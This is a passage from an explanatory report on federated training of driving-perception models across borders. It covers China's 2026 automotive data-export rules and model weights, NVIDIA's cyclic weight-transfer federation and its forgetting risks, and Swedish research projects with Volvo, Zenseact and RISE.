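| Could affect national technological security or an industry's competitiveness | No | No | Yes |

Even a small test fleet reaches these thresholds quickly. Fifty cars that each record eight hours a day collect 2,000 hours in five days. A single camera storing ten images a second passes ten million images after 278 hours. The face criterion has no minimum volume. If a camera image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a face 16 centimetres wide fills 32 pixels at about eight metres, so an ordinary drive through a city centre would probably meet the criterion.

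Blurring faces and plates addresses that criterion but not the others. According to 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) in *行稳致远*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, the pixel thresholds match those at which a national standard requires anonymisation. Recordings that count as mapping data also need a separate approval before the company can apply for the security assessment. 段 and colleagues add that companies with surveying licences usually process mapping data inside China, so few export it this way.

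When the recordings contain no important data, the export procedure depends on how many people they identify. This part of the guidelines builds on China's Personal Information Protection Law. A company needs the security assessment if it exports personal information on a million people or more in a year, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more. For 100,000 to a million people, or for sensitive information on fewer than 10,000, it can use a standard contract or a certification. Below 100,000 people, with nothing sensitive, most companies need none of these.

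Companies registered in a free-trade zone may export any data that is not on the zone's restricted list. But the Beijing Municipal Government's list includes the important data defined in the 2026 guidelines, so registering in Beijing's zone would not let a carmaker export footage that meets that definition.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts exports of personal data, including footage of identifiable people, but has no category like China's "important data". A company may send personal data outside the European Economic Area if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects it adequately, or if the company provides safeguards such as standard contractual clauses. The Commission has made such a decision for Japan but not for China.

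China and the EU are not formally negotiating on personal data, according to Geopolitechs. They have met twice to discuss data flows, but only for non-personal data, such as aggregated clinical-trial results. European officials worry that Chinese authorities could obtain EU citizens' data, and the boundary between personal and non-personal data is unclear. For example, battery readings linked to a vehicle identification number may count as personal data under the GDPR.

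### Model weights can need approval too

China's guidelines also cover the model weights that a federation sends to its server. The Ministry of Transport's 2025 consultation draft, *汽车数据出境安全指引（2025 版）（征求意见稿）*, defined algorithm parameters as the training parameters and weight coefficients of models for assisted or automated driving. In the final version, parameters count as important data if they meet any of the last three criteria in the table.

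The last criterion is the hardest to apply because, as 段 and colleagues point out, no list or number defines what could affect an industry's competitiveness, so each company has to argue its own case. They also note an exception for algorithms that come preinstalled in a car and that nobody can extract for use elsewhere. A Chinese client that sends its weights to a foreign server after every round would not qualify.

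The volume thresholds apply to features extracted from images and to data derived from the footage, but not to parameters, so a model trained on more than 2,000 hours of footage does not become important data for that reason alone. Several remedies for non-IID data send more than weights. In CFSI, for example, clients share the colour and brightness spectra of their images, and other methods upload features of individual images. Sharing either could make the thresholds apply to a federation that would avoid them by exchanging only weights.

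Inspection rules also affect privacy protection. Companies that transmit data abroad directly must keep all outgoing traffic for a week, samples of it for at least a month, and logs for three years. Inspectors must be able to read the contents. A client that splits its update into random-looking shares, as in the PPFLex method for traffic signs, would probably have to keep the original update too.

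An export application can take up to five months, and approval is not guaranteed (Larkin, 2026, *World's first automotive data route between Europe and China established*). A federation that exchanges weights every few hours could not apply for each exchange, so each approval would have to cover a series of updates.

### The data route announced in July 2026

Larkin reports that Catena-X, a network through which carmakers and suppliers exchange industrial data, has announced a new route meant to spare companies some of this work. It made the announcement together with the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers and VDA China. Zhonglian, a Chinese company, will operate the route, with a start planned for mid-November 2026.

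The route does not solve the problem for perception data. Its first use is the battery passport, a record of a battery's supply chain and carbon footprint that the EU will require for electric-car batteries from February 2027. Larkin does not mention camera, lidar or other driving recordings, or model weights. The partners plan further uses, and Catena-X works with a Chinese research centre with a mandate to define which data may leave the country. China and the EU have also agreed to set up a working group on automotive data, according to Geopolitechs. Until the centre or the working group produces rules for road footage, companies have to use the ordinary procedures.

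### NVIDIA's federation of two data centres

According to its *NVFLARE* topic page, NVIDIA published its account of cross-border training on 24 October 2024. By then the system had been in production for more than a year, and the number of data scientists using it had grown from two to about 30.

The two clients run different training systems. The server is on Amazon's cloud in Japan, and a second server in Hong Kong is for development. NVIDIA does not name the clients' countries. If one of them is in mainland China, every model it returns to Japan is an export under the 2026 guidelines, which came out more than a year after the post. NVIDIA argues that it complies with local rules because the raw data stay in the country, but in that case the weights might also require approval.

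NVIDIA did not rebuild its existing training software for federated learning. That software trains as before, and NVIDIA's open-source framework FLARE carries the weights between it and the server. The difficulties that NVIDIA describes were mostly practical:

- One client's data are in a private cloud that another company manages, so every change to the network settings needed several approvals.
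- Models grew well beyond their original size, 200 MB in one example, because converting them between file formats lost PyTorch's compression. NVIDIA removed the unnecessary conversions.
- Training runs last days or weeks, and some jobs stopped without explanation while the server waited indefinitely. The cause was network outages of five to ten minutes, and the FLARE team added a way to resume afterwards.

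By October 2024, NVIDIA had used the system to train and release a dozen driving models. They included WaitNet, which detects traffic lights, signs and road markings; RadarNet, which predicts obstacles from radar; and PredictionNet, which tracks objects and forecasts their paths. NVIDIA says most of the models "demonstrate equivalent or superior metrics compared to those trained locally".

This is NVIDIA's assessment of its own product, and it comes without scores. The word "most" implies that at least one model did worse than its local counterpart, but NVIDIA does not say which one or by how much. It also does not say which test data it used, and that choice could reverse the result. Suppose each country's own model scores 80 at home and 50 abroad, while the shared model scores 76 in both countries. Averaged over the two countries, the shared model scores 76 and the local models score 65.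 But the cars in each country would do better with their local model, which scores four points higher there.

In the one concrete example, a model trained in the US recognised a road sign only as a whole, whereas the federated model also recognised the numbers 80 and 12 on it. That would be a real benefit if the US recordings contained few such signs and the other client's recordings supplied them. A single image does not show how often the improvement occurs, or whether some other class got worse.

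NVIDIA also gives no baseline trained on pooled data, and the transfer rules would make one hard to obtain. The company could estimate part of the difference by splitting its US recordings between two simulated clients, training them in the same way as the real ones, and comparing the result with ordinary training on all the US data. This would probably underestimate the loss caused by federated training, because two parts of one country differ less than two countries do.

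### Training in turn instead of averaging

NVIDIA's clients take turns training, and the server collects updates from one client at a time "to prevent gradient conflicts". Under this method, called cyclic weight transfer or round-robin training, one client trains the model and returns it to the server, which passes it to the other client, and the cycle repeats. NVIDIA's *Allen Shen* profile credits Shen with inventing the company's patented version and describes it as standard in releasing NVIDIA's driving models.

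The method avoids averaging two networks that have moved apart, which can produce a model worse than either. The clients still want different models, though, so each can undo what the other has just done. The earlier example with losses $\tfrac12 w^2$ and $2(w-10)^2$ shows how strong this effect can be. With a learning rate of 0.1, $K$ local steps multiply the weight by $a = 0.9^K$ at client 1, and multiply its distance from 10 by $b = 0.6^K$ at client 2. After many cycles the weight at the end of client 2's turn is

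$$w = 10\,\frac{1-b}{1-ab},$$

and at the end of client 1's turn it is $a$ times that. The model never settles at one value.

| Training | Weight | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled | 8 | 32 | 8 | 20 |
| FedAvg, 10 steps | 6.04 | 18.2 | 31.3 | 24.8 |
| In turn, 10 steps each, client 1 last | 3.47 | 6.0 | 85.2 | 45.6 |
| In turn, 10 steps each, client 2 last | 9.96 | 49.6 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
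| In turn, 1 step each, client 1 last | 7.83 | 30.6 | 9.5 | 20.0 |
| In turn, 1 step each, client 2 last | 8.70 | 37.8 | 3.4 | 20.6 |

With ten steps per turn, client 2's loss rises from almost zero to 85 while client 1 trains. This is forgetting, and it makes the released model depend on which client trained last. With one step per turn, the model stays near the pooled optimum because alternating single steps is close to ordinary training on mixed batches. A lower learning rate also helps. At 0.01, the weight swings only between 7.60 and 8.41 with ten steps per turn.

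How much a real model forgets depends heavily on how long each data centre's turn at training lasts, which NVIDIA does not report. Short turns would be practical with two data centres, because a 200 MB model takes 16 seconds to send over an otherwise idle connection of 100 megabits per second, and a thousand transfers would take under five hours. However, several jobs share NVIDIA's connection, and the company says that this slows training.

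Batch normalisation can cause forgetting even when the learned weights hardly change. A common setting replaces a tenth of the stored mean and variance with the new batch's values at each step, so after 50 batches the previous client's statistics make up only 0.5% of the stored values. In the earlier brightness example, a client that drives by day has a mean of 10 and a variance of 4. If it trains last, the released model normalises a typical night value of 2 to −4, which is further off than the −2.5 that averaged statistics gave. NVIDIA does not say whether its models use batch normalisation.

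When Su and colleagues fine-tuned a detector, it lost a quarter of its mAP on American streets. Their fine-tuning resembled a single long turn of cyclic transfer. They did not test repeated turns, in which the first client's data would return every cycle, so the loss under cyclic transfer could be smaller. They also used far less data than NVIDIA's clients hold. Their results show that a driving detector can lose accuracy on one country's streets while it learns another's, but not how much accuracy NVIDIA's models would lose.

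A federation with two clients can check for forgetting without moving any footage. After each training turn, both data centres would run the model on their own validation images and send back only the scores, broken down by class and condition. The company could then release the version that scores best in its weaker country, rather than the latest one. If pedestrian recall at night in one country dropped each time the other country trained, the obvious next steps would be shorter turns or a penalty like FedProx's.

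Training in turn also takes longer, because one data centre's computers wait or do other work while the other trains. With FedAvg, both could train at once, but this would introduce the averaging errors described earlier.

### Volvo Cars, Zenseact and the Swedish projects

The Swedish work began with vehicles as clients. Volvo Cars and Zenseact ran a project with AI Sweden that had a budget of about SEK 5.5 million and funding from Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency. According to AI Sweden, the project was partly inspired by two students' master's project at Zenseact, which used labels generated on the vehicle.

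The project aimed to let each vehicle train on its own recordings, and it had access to Zenseact's and Volvo's development fleet. The partners wanted to learn which tools and network layouts suit large-scale training, and when to expect the model to meet its performance requirements. Volvo and Zenseact would then use the answers to set computing and storage requirements for their next generation of cars. AI Sweden's project page describes these goals but gives no detection scores, so it is evidence of industrial interest but not of perception reliability.

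Later projects deal with problems that the experiments on public datasets mostly avoid, such as cars having almost no labelled data. In *DREAM*, a 24-month project with a budget of SEK 15.8 million, the Swedish research institute RISE works with Zenseact, AI Sweden and the software company Scaleout. The partners plan to use self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled recordings, for example by predicting hidden parts of an image.

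The other problem is that carmakers change their sensors and computers. RISE's *Knowledge Transfer and Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Object Detection Models*, an advertisement for a master's thesis within the project, describes retraining for each new platform as costly and slow. FedAvg cannot help because it needs every client to use the same network. The researchers are studying distillation from the old platform's model to the new one's. This could preserve what the old model learned about rare situations, provided that distillation does not weaken performance on rare classes, as it did for riders in the segmentation experiments.

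RISE and Zenseact also work with NVIDIA's FLARE team in RISE's *DART* project. Its second phase, Vinnova's *DART2* (2026), runs from June 2026 to June 2027 with just under SEK 1 million in funding. The partners will test the same two techniques on autonomous-driving data in cross-silo settings, which are closer to NVIDIA's own system than to training on vehicles.

RISE has also announced a research paper with Zenseact in *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards*. The paper covers camera-based detection of obstacles and road users, training across cars without sending images to a data centre, and passing knowledge from one generation of cars to the next. The announcement's summary reports no scores. The announcement's illustration comes from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a public collection of camera, lidar and other recordings from several European countries.

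That dataset gives researchers a way to test federated training on European roads and compare it with a pooled baseline, which NVIDIA's real federation lacks. A master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Novelty-Aware Frame Selection for Streaming Object Detection*, uses it for both centralised and federated training. The thesis starts from the problem that cars record far more frames than they can train on, and that most frames are redundant. It ranks each frame by how unusual it is compared with a reference set of city images taken by day, using the Mahalanobis distance

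$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

where $x$ holds the frame's features, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference features. With a single feature this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the reference has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a frame at 11 scores 0.5 and a night frame at 2 scores 4.

Choosing frames this way changes what each client trains on, whereas most remedies for non-IID data change how the server combines the results. A car that drives mainly by day would spend more of its limited training time on its few night frames. The score can also favour frames that are unusual for irrelevant reasons, such as a dirty lens. The detector's features change as it learns, so the thesis's method updates the reference, the threshold and the scoring copy of the network together.

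### Customers' cars

Neither NVIDIA nor the Swedish partners describe training a perception model on customer-owned cars. NVIDIA's clients are data centres, and AI Sweden names a development fleet. According to the page for AI Sweden's student project *Fleet Learning*, Volvo and Zenseact train models "on cars all around the world". This is weak evidence of training on customers' cars, because the page doesn't specify whose cars they are and the students' own task was to look for bias in image metadata and compare ways of selecting clients.

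A development fleet lacks many of the difficulties of a customer fleet. Its operator can choose the routes, keep the cars connected and have staff label the recordings, whereas customers drive where they like, switch the car off during a training round and label nothing. The partners in the RISE project plan to collect a large dataset with a fleet of sensor-equipped vehicles and eventually make it public. If the recordings identify the vehicle, place and time, researchers could use them to measure how much data differ between real cars, even though the cars would not belong to customers.
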